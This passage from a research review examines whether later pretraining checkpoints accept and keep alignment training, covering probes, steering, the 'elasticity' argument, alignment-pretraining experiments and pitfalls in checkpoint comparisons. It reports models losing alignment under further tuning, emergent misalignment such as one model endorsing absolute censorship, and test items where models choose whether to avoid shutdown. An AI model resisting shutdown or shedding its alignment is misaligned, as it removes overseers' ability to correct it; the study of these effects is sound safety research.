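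One possible explanation for the sequence comes from a small linear model that sorts inputs into classes. The model reproduced all three phases only when some classes were much more common than others and it had fewer dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions.

Post-training changed the geometry too. In Tülu 3.1 8B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B, RankMe rose throughout SFT and DPO and fell during RL. After 2,400 steps of RL, the model did better than its starting point on competition mathematics with 16 attempts per problem, but worse with 256. This is consistent with sharpening. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

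Li and colleagues also fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B on Anthropic-HH and, separately, on AlpacaFarm, another instruction dataset. Later checkpoints had a higher RankMe and learned to predict Anthropic-HH responses better. But on AlpacaEval, the Anthropic-HH version's win rate against the AlpacaFarm version fell from 14% to 9%. They interpret this as growing sensitivity to the choice of fine-tuning data. The win rate could also have fallen because the AlpacaFarm version improved more, since both models changed with the checkpoint.

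These measures can't show when a feature such as honesty appears, because much of what a model uses lies outside the directions with the most variance. When Li and colleagues removed the top ten of these directions from OLMo 2 7B, its accuracy on SciQ barely changed, from 97.0% to 96.6%, but it fell to 15.5% when they kept only those ten. A direction that matters for alignment could therefore appear or disappear with little effect on RankMe.

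### Why high probe accuracy isn't enough

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Probes work on checkpoints that can't yet write coherent text, so they can detect features earlier than persona vectors can. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on OLMo 2 1B's early checkpoints to distinguish between the two sentences in nearly identical pairs.

The simplest moral test swaps one word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". In a harder test, the moral judgment depends on context. For example, lying to one's parents to protect a brother is different from lying to humiliate him, but neither "protect" nor "humiliate" is enough on its own to determine the judgment. The table compares the probes with a classifier that uses only which words occur. Token counts are approximate.

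| What the probe must detect | Pretraining when average accuracy first reaches 70% | Accuracy at 76 billion tokens | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word | 2 billion tokens | 96% | 86% |
| A positive or negative adjective | 4 billion tokens | 98% | 80% |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 11 billion tokens | 77% | 63% |
| A grammatical error | 13 billion tokens | 77% | 59% |

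The easier a test is to solve from the words alone, the earlier its probe reaches 70%. The first result, at 2 billion tokens, therefore shows mainly that OLMo 2 1B can distinguish words like "betrayed" from words like "greeted", not that it understands morality.

Reblitz-Richardson also trained the probe on three types of context-dependent sentence and tested it on a fourth, which shared almost none of their key words. Accuracy reached 78% at about 11 billion tokens and levelled off at around 82% by 19 billion. A classifier using words alone scored only about 60% on the same test at the final checkpoint. This is much better evidence that the model combines words into a moral meaning, and the feature still appears early in pretraining on this test.

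Two features can be equally easy for a probe to read but differ in how much noise they withstand. To measure this, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded the smallest amount that pushed the probe's accuracy below 60%. A feature is fragile if a small amount of noise is enough to do this.

On the simple moral test, the probe's accuracy had levelled off by about 8 billion tokens, but the noise it could withstand then fell from 18.3 to 4.7 by 76 billion. Most of this apparent growth in fragility came from the scale of the activations, because the same noise disturbs smaller activations more. After Reblitz-Richardson adjusted for scale, the figure changed little, from 13.8 to 15.0. So the experiment doesn't show that the moral feature became more fragile or more robust after accuracy levelled off.

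Better evidence comes from fine-tuning one very early checkpoint, at about 2 billion tokens, on three different texts: fairy tales and fables, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and writing by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 74 to 75% for all three. After adjustment for scale, the probe withstood noise of 1.37 in the model trained on repeated statements, 1.75 in the fairy-tale model and 1.87 in the Darwin model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the first two is 0.01 to 0.91, so the effect is uncertain. The result suggests that training directly on moral rules can leave a more fragile feature than training on ordinary stories, even when probe accuracy is about the same.

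Probe accuracy also doesn't show whether the model uses the information a probe detects. In an exploratory test on the final pretraining checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B, probes worked best on the middle layers, while intervening on the earliest layer had the largest effect on moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson cautions that the test lacked a control and that the best layer for probing was unstable.

Steering is a stronger test because it changes what the model writes, but it can also mislead because a high average score can hide many failures. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering had the intended effect on average but often pushed individual responses the opposite way. It worked better where activations for the two behaviours were further apart. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language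 Models* (2026) reports the same relationship across several model families. Features that are easy to read are therefore often easier to steer.

### From a feature to stable behaviour

The persona prompts explicitly describe Alex as cruel or flattering, but an aligned assistant must recognize without such a cue when honesty or refusal is called for, even in situations that fine-tuning didn't cover, and must keep behaving that way after further training. A fixed alignment recipe therefore has to find a feature and connect it to the right situations. A checkpoint may represent a trait well enough to continue a story about Alex long before fine-tuning can make that connection.

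Moskvoretskii and colleagues cite evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a checkpoint could recognise a dangerous request but still not refuse it reliably after fine-tuning. SFT could also build a new feature instead of using one that appeared early.

Reblitz-Richardson describes a 2024 study in which Qian and colleagues trained probes for five aspects of trustworthiness on Amber's 360 pretraining checkpoints. Such studies can show when information becomes readable, but finding out when a model becomes alignable also requires post-training the same checkpoints.

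One experiment could connect the two. Researchers could take about a dozen OLMo 3 7B checkpoints, concentrated in the first few hundred billion tokens, and choose several behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, admitting uncertainty and disagreeing with a mistaken user. At each checkpoint, they would:

1. Measure how well probes read the relevant features on new types of sentence, and how strongly the features steer the model.
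2. Apply the same SFT and DPO recipe several times, with a range of learning rates.
3. Test the behaviour on unfamiliar requests, then again after harmless fine-tuning on another task.
4. Repeat the alignment training while blocking the base model's direction for that behaviour, and compare the result with blocking a random direction.

Comparing several behaviours matters because almost everything improves with more pretraining. A feature and a behaviour could both appear at 100 billion tokens only because the model had become better at language. If behaviours whose features appear late also become trainable late, that would be better evidence of a connection. If blocking a feature's direction made one behaviour much harder to teach without affecting the others, alignment training would probably be using that feature. If blocking it made no difference, the point at which the feature first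 appeared would be weak evidence of when the model became ready for alignment training.

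## Do later checkpoints accept and keep alignment training better?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly with a full alignment recipe. In the closest experiment, researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, to teach them a behaviour, then trained them to do the opposite. The first behaviour disappeared faster from the later checkpoints. This result covers only how well a behaviour lasts, so later checkpoints could still learn it more quickly or be more likely to apply it in new situations.

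### Four parts of alignability

Alignability is easier to study as four separate measurements. Pₙ is the recipe P with only n training examples, and Q is some later training.

- Behaviour reached is the score after the full recipe, S(P(θ(t))), on requests like those in the training data.
- Examples needed is the smallest n for which Pₙ(θ(t)) reaches a chosen score.
- Generalization is the score of P(θ(t)) on kinds of request that the recipe didn't cover.
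- Persistence is the score after further training, S(Q(P(θ(t)))), compared with the score before it.

The invented figures below show how one checkpoint can do well on some of these and badly on another.

| Measurement | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused after the full recipe | 88% | 94% |
| Examples needed to reach 80% refusal | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| New kinds of harmful request refused | 55% | 82% |
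| Harmful requests refused after later tuning on mathematics | 80% | 65% |

The late checkpoint is better on the first three measurements, but it loses 29 points after the mathematics tuning, while the early checkpoint loses only 8. Progressive sensitivity could produce this pattern. Someone who planned to fine-tune the assistant again might prefer the early checkpoint, but would otherwise prefer the late one.

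Judging whether alignment training persists requires both the final score and the size of the drop. A checkpoint that refuses only 10% of harmful requests after that training can lose at most 10 points, so a small drop may mean that the training never worked.

Refusal tests also need to include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which compares base and instruction-tuned models from several families, reports that base models almost never refuse. Instruction tuning makes them refuse harmful requests reliably, but they also refuse more harmless ones. Since base models' refusal scores are close to zero, we can't use them to tell which of two base checkpoints is readier for alignment training. The same was true of MNLI in OLMo-1B, where the difference between checkpoints appeared only after fine-tuning.

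So far, researchers who compare checkpoints have mostly measured general instruction following, rather than safety, at the end of post-training. OLMo-1B's decline on AlpacaEval is an example.

### The elasticity argument

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that more pretraining makes alignment easier to undo. They call a model elastic if a little further training can mostly restore its behavior from before alignment.

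The argument treats a language model as a way to compress text. A model that gives a token probability p can store it in about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes 3. The compression rate is the text's compressed length divided by its original length. Lowering the training loss is therefore the same as compressing the training text better.

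The argument has three steps:

1. Call the pretraining data D₁, the much smaller alignment data D₂, and the even smaller data from later tuning D₃.
2. Treat the model as if it had learned all three as a single pool, in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size.
3. Work out how the compression of D₁ and D₂ changes as D₃ grows.

Ji and colleagues conclude that later tuning changes the compression of the alignment data (D₂) about |D₁|/|D₂| times as fast as the compression of the pretraining data (D₁), up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, later tuning should disturb the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. The pretraining data grows throughout a run, so by this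 argument later checkpoints should lose their alignment more easily.

However, the proof gives this prediction little support, because it pools the data and so ignores the order of training. Suppose a model learns from 3 trillion tokens of pretraining text and then 3 million tokens of alignment data. In the pool, the alignment data would have a weight of one in a million and hardly affect the model. In practice, fine-tuning on that much data can change a model's behaviour considerably, because it comes last.

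The theorem also has a sign problem. Ji and colleagues define a normalized compression rate as a constant minus the ordinary rate, so a higher value means better compression, but they interpret higher values as worse. Under their definition, the theorem implies that later tuning improves the model's fit to the alignment data. At best, it supports a claim about the relative size of the two changes, not their direction.

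### Reversing the tuning

The experiments are better evidence than the proof. Ji and colleagues first tested whether fine-tuning is easier to undo than to continue. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B separately on each of three datasets, saving three copies of the model during each run. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and vice versa.

Training later copies on earlier copies' responses gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. But the two directions use different target text, and the earlier copies' responses may just be easier to predict. All three base models had finished pretraining, so this experiment can't show what happens at earlier pretraining checkpoints.

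The second experiment is more relevant:

1. Fine-tune a base model on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one behaviour.
2. Fine-tune the result on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour.
3. Measure how quickly the first behaviour disappears.

One version used positive and then negative film reviews from IMDb. The score was the proportion of the model's own reviews that a classifier judged positive. The other used safe and then unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of conversations labelled for safety, and a separate model scored the safety of each response.

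Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B models trained on more examples of the first behaviour initially scored better. But their scores fell faster during training on the opposite behaviour, and ended up worse than those of models trained on fewer examples. Ji and colleagues call this rebound.

To see whether rebound depends on pretraining, they repeated the experiment with TinyLlama checkpoints at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens (about 1,800 to 2,700 per parameter). With more pretraining, the score fell faster at first and more slowly later, on both film reviews and safety. They found the same trend on film reviews with checkpoints at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 trillion tokens (about 90 to 900 per parameter). The trend also appeared in the three later checkpoints when they used DPO to reverse the behaviour.

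The trend is consistent, but its size is hard to judge because Ji and colleagues present these results only as charts. Their main comparison of checkpoints also pools results across the different amounts of first-stage data, so it does not show whether later checkpoints needed fewer examples to learn the behaviour. This is one of the four parts of alignability, and the experiment could have measured it.

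### Resistance or ordinary forgetting?

At least two explanations besides elasticity, the idea that the model resists alignment, also predict a faster reversal. They differ from elasticity mainly in what they predict when the later training is unrelated to the aligned behaviour.

| Explanation | After training on an unrelated task | After training on the opposite behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoints are pulled back towards their pretraining | They return to the base model's behaviour | They return quickly to the base model's behaviour, then level off |
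| Later checkpoints are more sensitive to any weight change | They lose the aligned behaviour and other abilities | They change quickly and may go past the base model's behaviour |
| Later checkpoints learn faster from examples | They change little | They change quickly and may go past the base model's behaviour |

Ji and colleagues used only examples of the opposite behaviour in the second stage, so all three explanations predict the fast initial fall. The slower fall afterwards doesn't distinguish between them either. A model could level off because it has returned to its pretrained behaviour, or because it has already learned most of what the opposite examples can teach. Comparing the final score with the base model's score would help to tell which.

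One control makes it less convincing to describe the effect as resistance to alignment. Ji and colleagues trained Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on negative reviews first and positive ones second. The models still rebounded, and larger models rebounded more, so the effect isn't specific to good behaviour. This control varied model size rather than pretraining length, so it can't show that the TinyLlama trend also holds when the training order is reversed.

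Forgetting alone doesn't explain as easily why more training on the first behaviour can lead to a worse final score. It might bring two models down to the same level, but it wouldn't normally make the model that started higher finish lower. The extra examples might have taught the model the task's format, which would help it learn the opposite behaviour from similar examples. This is a guess that Ji and colleagues didn't test.

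In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied models with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained on 550 billion tokens, or about 80 per parameter. After SFT and DPO, they trained the models on another 728 million tokens of unrelated multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models kept roughly the same rate of misaligned answers and didn't return to their pretrained behaviour. Tice and colleagues report that they didn't find the elasticity that Ji and colleagues predicted.

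This is a weak test, though, because post-training hadn't changed the ordinary model's behaviour much. The base model chose misaligned actions on 45% of the test questions, and the post-trained one on 34 to 41%, depending on the prompt. A return to the pretrained behaviour would therefore have been a small change. The later training also included questions in the same format as the test, which may have helped preserve the answers.

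On this evidence, I think the TinyLlama result is better described as greater sensitivity to opposing examples than as resistance to alignment. If TinyLlama's learning rate fell during the run, as is usual, a sharper loss around later checkpoints could explain part of the trend. Researchers could check by training copies of each aligned checkpoint separately on the opposite behaviour, an unrelated task, and a new behaviour that is related but not opposite. A general increase in sensitivity should affect all three.

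### When should alignment data enter pretraining?

Other experiments add alignment data to pretraining itself and vary when that data is introduced. They change the pretraining data, so they don't compare ordinary checkpoints under one post-training recipe.

The idea dates back at least to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, about 27 per parameter. In its most successful method, conditional training, an automatic scorer labels each sentence or line as good or bad, and the model learns to predict the text along with its label. Users then put the "good" label at the start of the prompt to get better output. On one task, this reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

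To test whether the timing of feedback matters, Korbak and colleagues took checkpoints from ordinary pretraining at 50% and 90% of the data and trained them with feedback for the rest of the budget. A test for personal information, such as names and email addresses, detected 1.3 items per 1,000 characters for the model trained with feedback throughout, 1.8 for the model with feedback in the second half, and 2.3 for the model with feedback only in the last 10%.

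Starting earlier gave better results, but it also meant more feedback. The model that started halfway had five times as much training with feedback as the one that started at 90%. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. They didn't give both checkpoints the same number of tokens with feedback, so their results don't show whether the later checkpoint was harder to align.

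In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens (about 350 per parameter). Their safety data included harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In some versions, they also inserted a warning marker into harmful text. They introduced this data at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or not at all. Before the safety data began, the models trained only on text classed as safe.

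All the models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusal. With ordinary sampling, the models that got the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, both before and after instruction tuning. The base model that never got the safety data was the least safe, even though it had seen only safe text.

The best time to start adding safety data changed when Sam and colleagues used the warning marker to choose the output. Their method keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly drops the half most likely to lead to the marker. This worked best when the safety data was included from the start. Starting early also made it easier for a linear probe to separate safe from harmful text. The models with the clearest internal distinction therefore weren't the safest under ordinary sampling, which is another reason not to treat a distinction that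 a probe can detect as evidence of aligned behaviour.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge that starting earlier also gives a model more safety data. They argue that timing must matter too, because the models with the most safety data weren't always the safest. But that only shows that more data isn't always better. An intermediate amount could be best regardless of when it is introduced. They report the attack success rates only in charts, so it is hard to judge how much better a later start was.

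In a closer comparison, Tice and colleagues generated documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and take the aligned option. They added these documents throughout pretraining, only during midtraining, or in a short extra stage after midtraining. Every model went through the same SFT and DPO. Each test question offered an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding shutdown.

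The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on questions related to the documents. The prompts for the first two columns of results told the model that it was an AI, and the prompt for the last column also told it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| When the model saw the documents | Tokens of documents | Base model | After SFT and DPO | After SFT and DPO, with the fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
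| Never | 0 | 44.7 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0 | 20.2 | 13.8 |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 14.4 | 9.4 |

Before post-training, the documents had the largest effect when the model saw them late. After post-training, the model that had seen them throughout did slightly better than the model that had seen them last, though with the fuller prompt the two did equally well. After post-training, the models also ranked in the same order on questions about topics the documents didn't cover, so they hadn't just memorized particular answers.

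The last two rows best separate timing from quantity, because both models were trained on the same amount of alignment data. The later start gave better results before and after post-training. But the documents made up about 1% of midtraining and half of the extra stage, so the benefit may come from their higher concentration rather than the later checkpoint.

The benefit also survived post-training better when the documents had appeared throughout. Misaligned answers rose by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points when the documents had appeared at the end. Longer exposure may have made the behaviour more persistent, but the model with documents throughout was also trained on eleven times as many of them.

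Adding documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining raised the base model's rate of misaligned choices to 50.8%, but post-training lowered it to 26.8%, well below the 41.0% of the model without added documents. Adding them only at the end of pretraining led to a rate of 73.5% before post-training and 47.5% after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

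Each version was pretrained only once, and the error bars cover variation in prompt wording, not between training runs. This matters more for the small differences between starting points than for the large difference between including and omitting the documents.

### Does the behaviour survive further training?

Whether alignment lasts depends heavily on what the model is trained on afterwards. Sam and colleagues fine-tuned their instruction-tuned models on GSM8K for one pass. Earlier research found that even harmless training like this can weaken refusals. The model that had received safety data after about 20% of pretraining remained the safest under ordinary sampling.

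*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gives a clearer example of two models that accept alignment training equally well but don't keep it equally well. In one experiment, two copies of a Pythia checkpoint from step 24,000 (about 50 billion tokens) were each pretrained on another 500 million tokens, one on web text and the other on safety data. Both then went through the same SFT and DPO, with three runs of each.

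In the paper's main comparison, the two kinds of model had close scores on refusal, general ability and instruction following after SFT, but the model with safety data then lost less of its refusal behaviour during DPO and during RL on a number puzzle. However, the models differed in the content of their last stretch of pretraining, not in its length.

The models were much less resistant to harmful training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Earlier work had found that such narrow training can make a model misaligned in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. All four models showed this effect after training on each dataset. For example, after training on risky financial advice, the model whose pretraining had included alignment documents throughout recommended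 absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

None of the four pretraining conditions consistently protected against this. Tice and colleagues tested an ordinary model, one trained without most AI-related text, one trained with documents about aligned AI throughout, and one trained with documents about misaligned AI throughout. They didn't test the models that received documents only in the later stages, so the result doesn't show whether a different starting point would have helped.

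How well a checkpoint keeps its alignment training depends on the kind of training that follows. The same alignment documents had a benefit that lasted through hundreds of millions of tokens of harmless training but gave no reliable protection against a small, harmful dataset. A study that reports only one kind of further training could easily give the wrong impression of how well alignment lasts.

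### The missing checkpoint study

A limited search turned up no study that applies a full SFT and preference-tuning recipe to many successive checkpoints and measures refusal, honesty or harmlessness. The nearest results each lack part of the design:

| Study | What differs between the models | Why it doesn't answer the question |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Length of ordinary pretraining | Small datasets for single behaviours, with no full alignment recipe |
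| Korbak and colleagues | When training with feedback begins | Later starts also get less feedback |
| Sam and colleagues | When safety data enters pretraining | All models finish pretraining before the same post-training |
| Tice and colleagues | When documents about AI enter training | The models differ in their data and have nearly equal pretraining lengths |
| *Similar Models Learn Differently* | Content of the last 500 million tokens | The two copies have equal pretraining lengths |
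| *How I Aligned Your Model* | Stage of post-training | It compares base and tuned models, not successive base checkpoints |

Only the TinyLlama experiment varies the length of ordinary pretraining while keeping the later training fixed. It provides some evidence about persistence but little about the other three parts of alignability.

A full study would take relatively little compute if the checkpoints already existed. Tice and colleagues estimate that one full training run for their 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 20,000 GPU hours. SFT used about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total, and DPO took 5 hours on six GPUs. Applying the same recipe to ten checkpoints might therefore take around 2,000 GPU hours, not counting repeated runs or tests.

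To measure persistence fairly, researchers would need to make two comparisons. Using the same recipe for every checkpoint would show what a developer would get in practice. Stopping alignment training when each checkpoint reached the same refusal rate, say 80%, would show whether later checkpoints lose the behaviour faster from the same starting point.

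## What can a checkpoint comparison prove, and what can mislead it?

A checkpoint comparison can show that later checkpoints of a run do better or worse than earlier ones on one test after the same post-training recipe. It doesn't prove that the extra pretraining tokens made the difference, because the training data, the learning rate and the fit between recipe and checkpoint may also change. It also can't always show how much of a finished model's ability came from pretraining, since that question sometimes has no single answer.

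### Two checkpoints and two recipes

Suppose researchers post-train an early and a late checkpoint with SFT alone and with SFT followed by DPO, and get these invented scores:

| | SFT | SFT, then DPO | Effect of adding DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Late checkpoint | 46 | 72 | +26 |
| Effect of more pretraining | +6 | +22 | |

More pretraining adds 6 points if the recipe stops at SFT and 22 if DPO follows. The gap between these two effects is the interaction:

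(72 − 50) − (46 − 40) = 16.

The total gain from the lowest score to the highest is 32 points. Changing the checkpoint first and the recipe second attributes 6 of those points (19%) to pretraining, while changing the recipe first attributes 22 (69%). Averaging the two orders gives 44%, but that splits the interaction equally, which the scores don't require.

If the late checkpoint had scored 56 with DPO, the interaction would be zero, and pretraining would account for 6 of the 16 points gained, whichever change is counted first. A percentage "due to pretraining" is therefore meaningful only when the interaction is small compared with the total gain. Otherwise, reporting all four scores is better.

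*EvoLM* provides a real example, although it uses separate runs instead of checkpoints from one run. Its 4B models were pretrained on 80 or 160 billion tokens (20 or 40 per parameter), then trained further on mathematics, and finally given SFT with or without RL. The score is the percentage of mathematics problems for which the model's most common answer out of 16 was correct.

| Pretraining tokens | SFT | SFT, then RL |
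|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 13.2 | 20.0 |
| 160 billion | 26.4 | 34.8 |

The interaction is only 1.6 points out of a total gain of 21.6, so pretraining's share of the gain is between 61% and 69%. But the sign of the interaction depends on whether RL's gains are measured in points or as a percentage of the SFT score. RL added 6.8 points (52%) to the model with less pretraining and 8.4 points (32%) to the model with more.

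The same study also found that the effect of RL depended strongly on the further training on mathematics. Without that training, RL could make a 1B model worse than SFT alone, and the gain from RL tended to grow as the amount of that training increased. *SPT* (2026) uses a similar crossed design, testing several kinds of midtraining data with both general instruction tuning and SFT for calling software functions.

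### When the training data changes

If a developer changes the data mixture partway through a run, the checkpoints before and after the change differ in both data and token count. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) measured how much the data alone can matter. They pretrained Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens each. They trained the control models only on C4 web text, and switched the others partway to a mixture of C4 and more specialised data. They then ran SFT on every model with the same datasets, choosing settings separately for each checkpoint and using five runs per result.

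The table gives losses for the 1B model, at about 128 tokens per parameter. Lower is better.

| Data mixed into C4 | Python code, after SFT on it | GSM8K, after SFT on it | C4, after SFT on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.134 |
| 20% code | 1.888 | 0.927 | 3.158 |
| 12% mathematics | 2.175 | 0.851 | 3.018 |
| 5% instructions (FLAN) | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.135 |

All these models saw the same number of tokens, yet adding code lowered perplexity on Python by 25%. If a run had switched to this mixture between two checkpoints, a plot of perplexity against token count would make the improvement look like a result of longer pretraining. The effect was also very specific, since none of the mixtures changed the loss by more than 0.02 on SciQ or on LIMA, a small instruction dataset.

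A change of data can also make a checkpoint look less fragile. The model with added mathematics predicted web text better after GSM8K tuning than the control did, even though it had trained on less web text. Liu and colleagues explain this with an upper limit on forgetting. Let J_P be the loss on pretraining text, J_T the loss on the fine-tuning task, J_T* the lowest value J_T can take, and η the fine-tuning learning rate. If η is small enough, fine-tuning from weights θ₀ raises J_P by at most

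−η Σ ∇J_P · ∇J_T + Lη (J_T(θ₀) − J_T*),

where the sum runs over the fine-tuning steps and L limits the curvature of J_P. The sum lowers the limit when steps that help with the task also help with pretraining text. The last term shrinks when the checkpoint already does well on the task. Midtraining on related data can therefore reduce forgetting by leaving fine-tuning less to do. But this is only an upper limit, and a lower limit doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

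The effects of a switch develop at different speeds, so leaving out the first checkpoint after it wouldn't solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of a 160-million-parameter model, the advantage on code appeared soon after code entered the mixture, at about 12.6 billion tokens. The advantage on web text became clear only after roughly 20,000 steps, or 42 billion tokens.

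The timing of the switch matters too. In the 70- and 160-million-parameter models, a mixture with 80% code gave the best result on code when it started early, but when it started at 105 billion tokens, it did much worse than a mixture with 10% code. The total amount of code doesn't explain this pattern. Starting at 84 billion tokens with 30% code did worse than starting at 42 billion with 10%, even though it gave the model more code by the end (about 13 billion tokens, compared with about 9 billion). Liu and colleagues suggest that the model had become less able to adapt. The cosine schedule had also lowered the learning rate by then, which could have the same effect.

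*Olmo 3* shows how large these differences can be in a current model. Ai2 compared candidate midtraining mixtures by training on 100 billion tokens of each. A mixture weighted towards mathematics, code and reasoning scored 60.8 on mathematics, while one weighted towards general questions scored 27.5. The 33-point difference came from the choice of data, since both runs used the same number of midtraining tokens.

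They also put each main candidate through SFT, because a better base model might not produce a better finished one. The table shows three of their five rounds, and its two columns use different tests.

| Candidate mixture | Base average | Average after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 49.7 | 35.2 |
| Round 3 | 50.7 | 35.3 |
| Round 5 | 53.1 | 37.3 |

Between rounds 1 and 3, the base average rose by 1.0 but the average after SFT hardly changed. Between rounds 3 and 5, both rose by at least 2 points. The table has no error bars, so the smaller changes could be noise.

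About 6% of the final mixture is also instruction data and another 8% is worked reasoning, so a checkpoint from the end of midtraining, unlike an earlier one, has already had something like SFT before post-training begins.

Even the format of midtraining data can distort a comparison. In one of Ai2's tests, adding instruction data with special chat markers lowered the GSM8K score from 49.4 to 0. The model began printing the markers in its answers, which mostly disrupted the automatic scoring. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.0.

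The simplest precaution is to compare checkpoints only within one stage of pretraining. If researchers need to compare across a change of data, they can use the control from Ai2's smaller tests, in which one copy of a checkpoint trains on 5 billion tokens of a new dataset and 5 billion of web text, and another trains on 10 billion of web text.

### Scores near the floor or the ceiling

A test can't distinguish checkpoints if they all fail it or all pass it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) has examples of both problems. Versions of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, were midtrained on different documents and then fine-tuned in several ways. The test cases set an answer labelled "Charter" against one labelled "coin".

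Before fine-tuning, the models trained on 1 million tokens of documents, and two of those trained on 5 million, gave unreadable answers in 54% to 95% of cases. Their Charter scores of 1 to 11% therefore reflect a failure to answer in the right format as much as a preference. After the "100%" fine-tuning treatment, the same models all scored 95 or 96%. That one-point gap is within the sampling error for 3,000 test cases, and each result comes from a single training run.

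The documents may have made little difference, since these models also scored close together, at 10 to 12%, after a treatment labelled "agreement only". But the scores of 95 and 96% are weak evidence of this, because they left almost no room for one model to do better. Harder questions or fewer fine-tuning examples would lower the scores enough for any difference to show.

### How long should fine-tuning last?

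Using the same number of passes for every checkpoint can favour the one that learns faster. These invented scores show how the choice of stopping point can reverse a result:

| Passes over the data | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 58 |
| 3 | 61 | 70 |
| 10 | 74 | 73 |

After three passes, the late checkpoint leads by 9 points, but after ten it is 1 point behind. It needs less fine-tuning but doesn't reach a higher score.

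The best stopping point also depends on the test. *EvoLM* took a 1B model with 160 billion tokens of general pretraining and ran SFT on 100,000 mathematics examples for different numbers of passes, up to 32. Mathematics scores rose until about eight passes and then levelled off, while scores on other kinds of reasoning peaked at two to four passes and then fell. If a late checkpoint learns faster, three passes might take it past its peak on these other reasoning tests while an early checkpoint is still improving. The late checkpoint would then look more fragile, even though it only needed fewer passes.

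Testing each model several times during fine-tuning avoids the problem. Researchers can then compare checkpoints both after the same number of fine-tuning examples and at the point where each performs best.

### The same settings or the best settings?

Researchers must also decide whether to use one learning rate for every checkpoint or to choose the best rate for each. The two approaches answer different questions, as this invented example shows:

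| Fine-tuning learning rate | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 52 | 60 |
| 3×10⁻⁵ | 58 | 57 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 55 | 45 |

With the learning rate fixed at 10⁻⁴, more pretraining lowers the score by 10 points. With the best rate for each checkpoint, it raises the score from 58 to 60. The fixed-rate comparison shows the effect of reusing the same procedure on newer checkpoints, while the tuned comparison shows what each checkpoint can reach after a search for good settings. Both are valid, but a decline at a fixed rate doesn't mean the later checkpoint is a worse starting point.

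Tuning the learning rate can also bias the comparison. If seven learning rates were equally good and each score had random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the seven scores would be about 1.35 points too high on average. This bias cancels out between checkpoints only if their scores are equally noisy. Researchers should choose the rate on separate validation data, then repeat the fine-tuning at that rate with new random seeds. If the best rate is the highest or lowest one tried, they also need to extend the range.

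### Locating a turning point

A peak in a curve with few checkpoints is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose six checkpoints have the same true score and the noise is independent. The highest measured score will come before the last checkpoint five times out of six, so the curve will appear to decline at the end. A decline must therefore be large compared with the noise to count as evidence of a turning point.

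Even if a peak is real, it could lie anywhere between the tested checkpoints on either side of the best one, as with OLMo-1B. Researchers could test more checkpoints in that interval. They could also resample the fine-tuning runs many times, record which checkpoint scores highest each time, and report the range of those checkpoints.

### Would another pretraining run give the same curve?

Repeated fine-tuning can't show how much a result depends on one particular pretraining run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the best public evidence on how much results vary between pretraining runs. It added nine new runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten per size including the originals. Each run used about 300 billion tokens. The runs differ in initial weights and in how the data was shuffled and grouped into batches.

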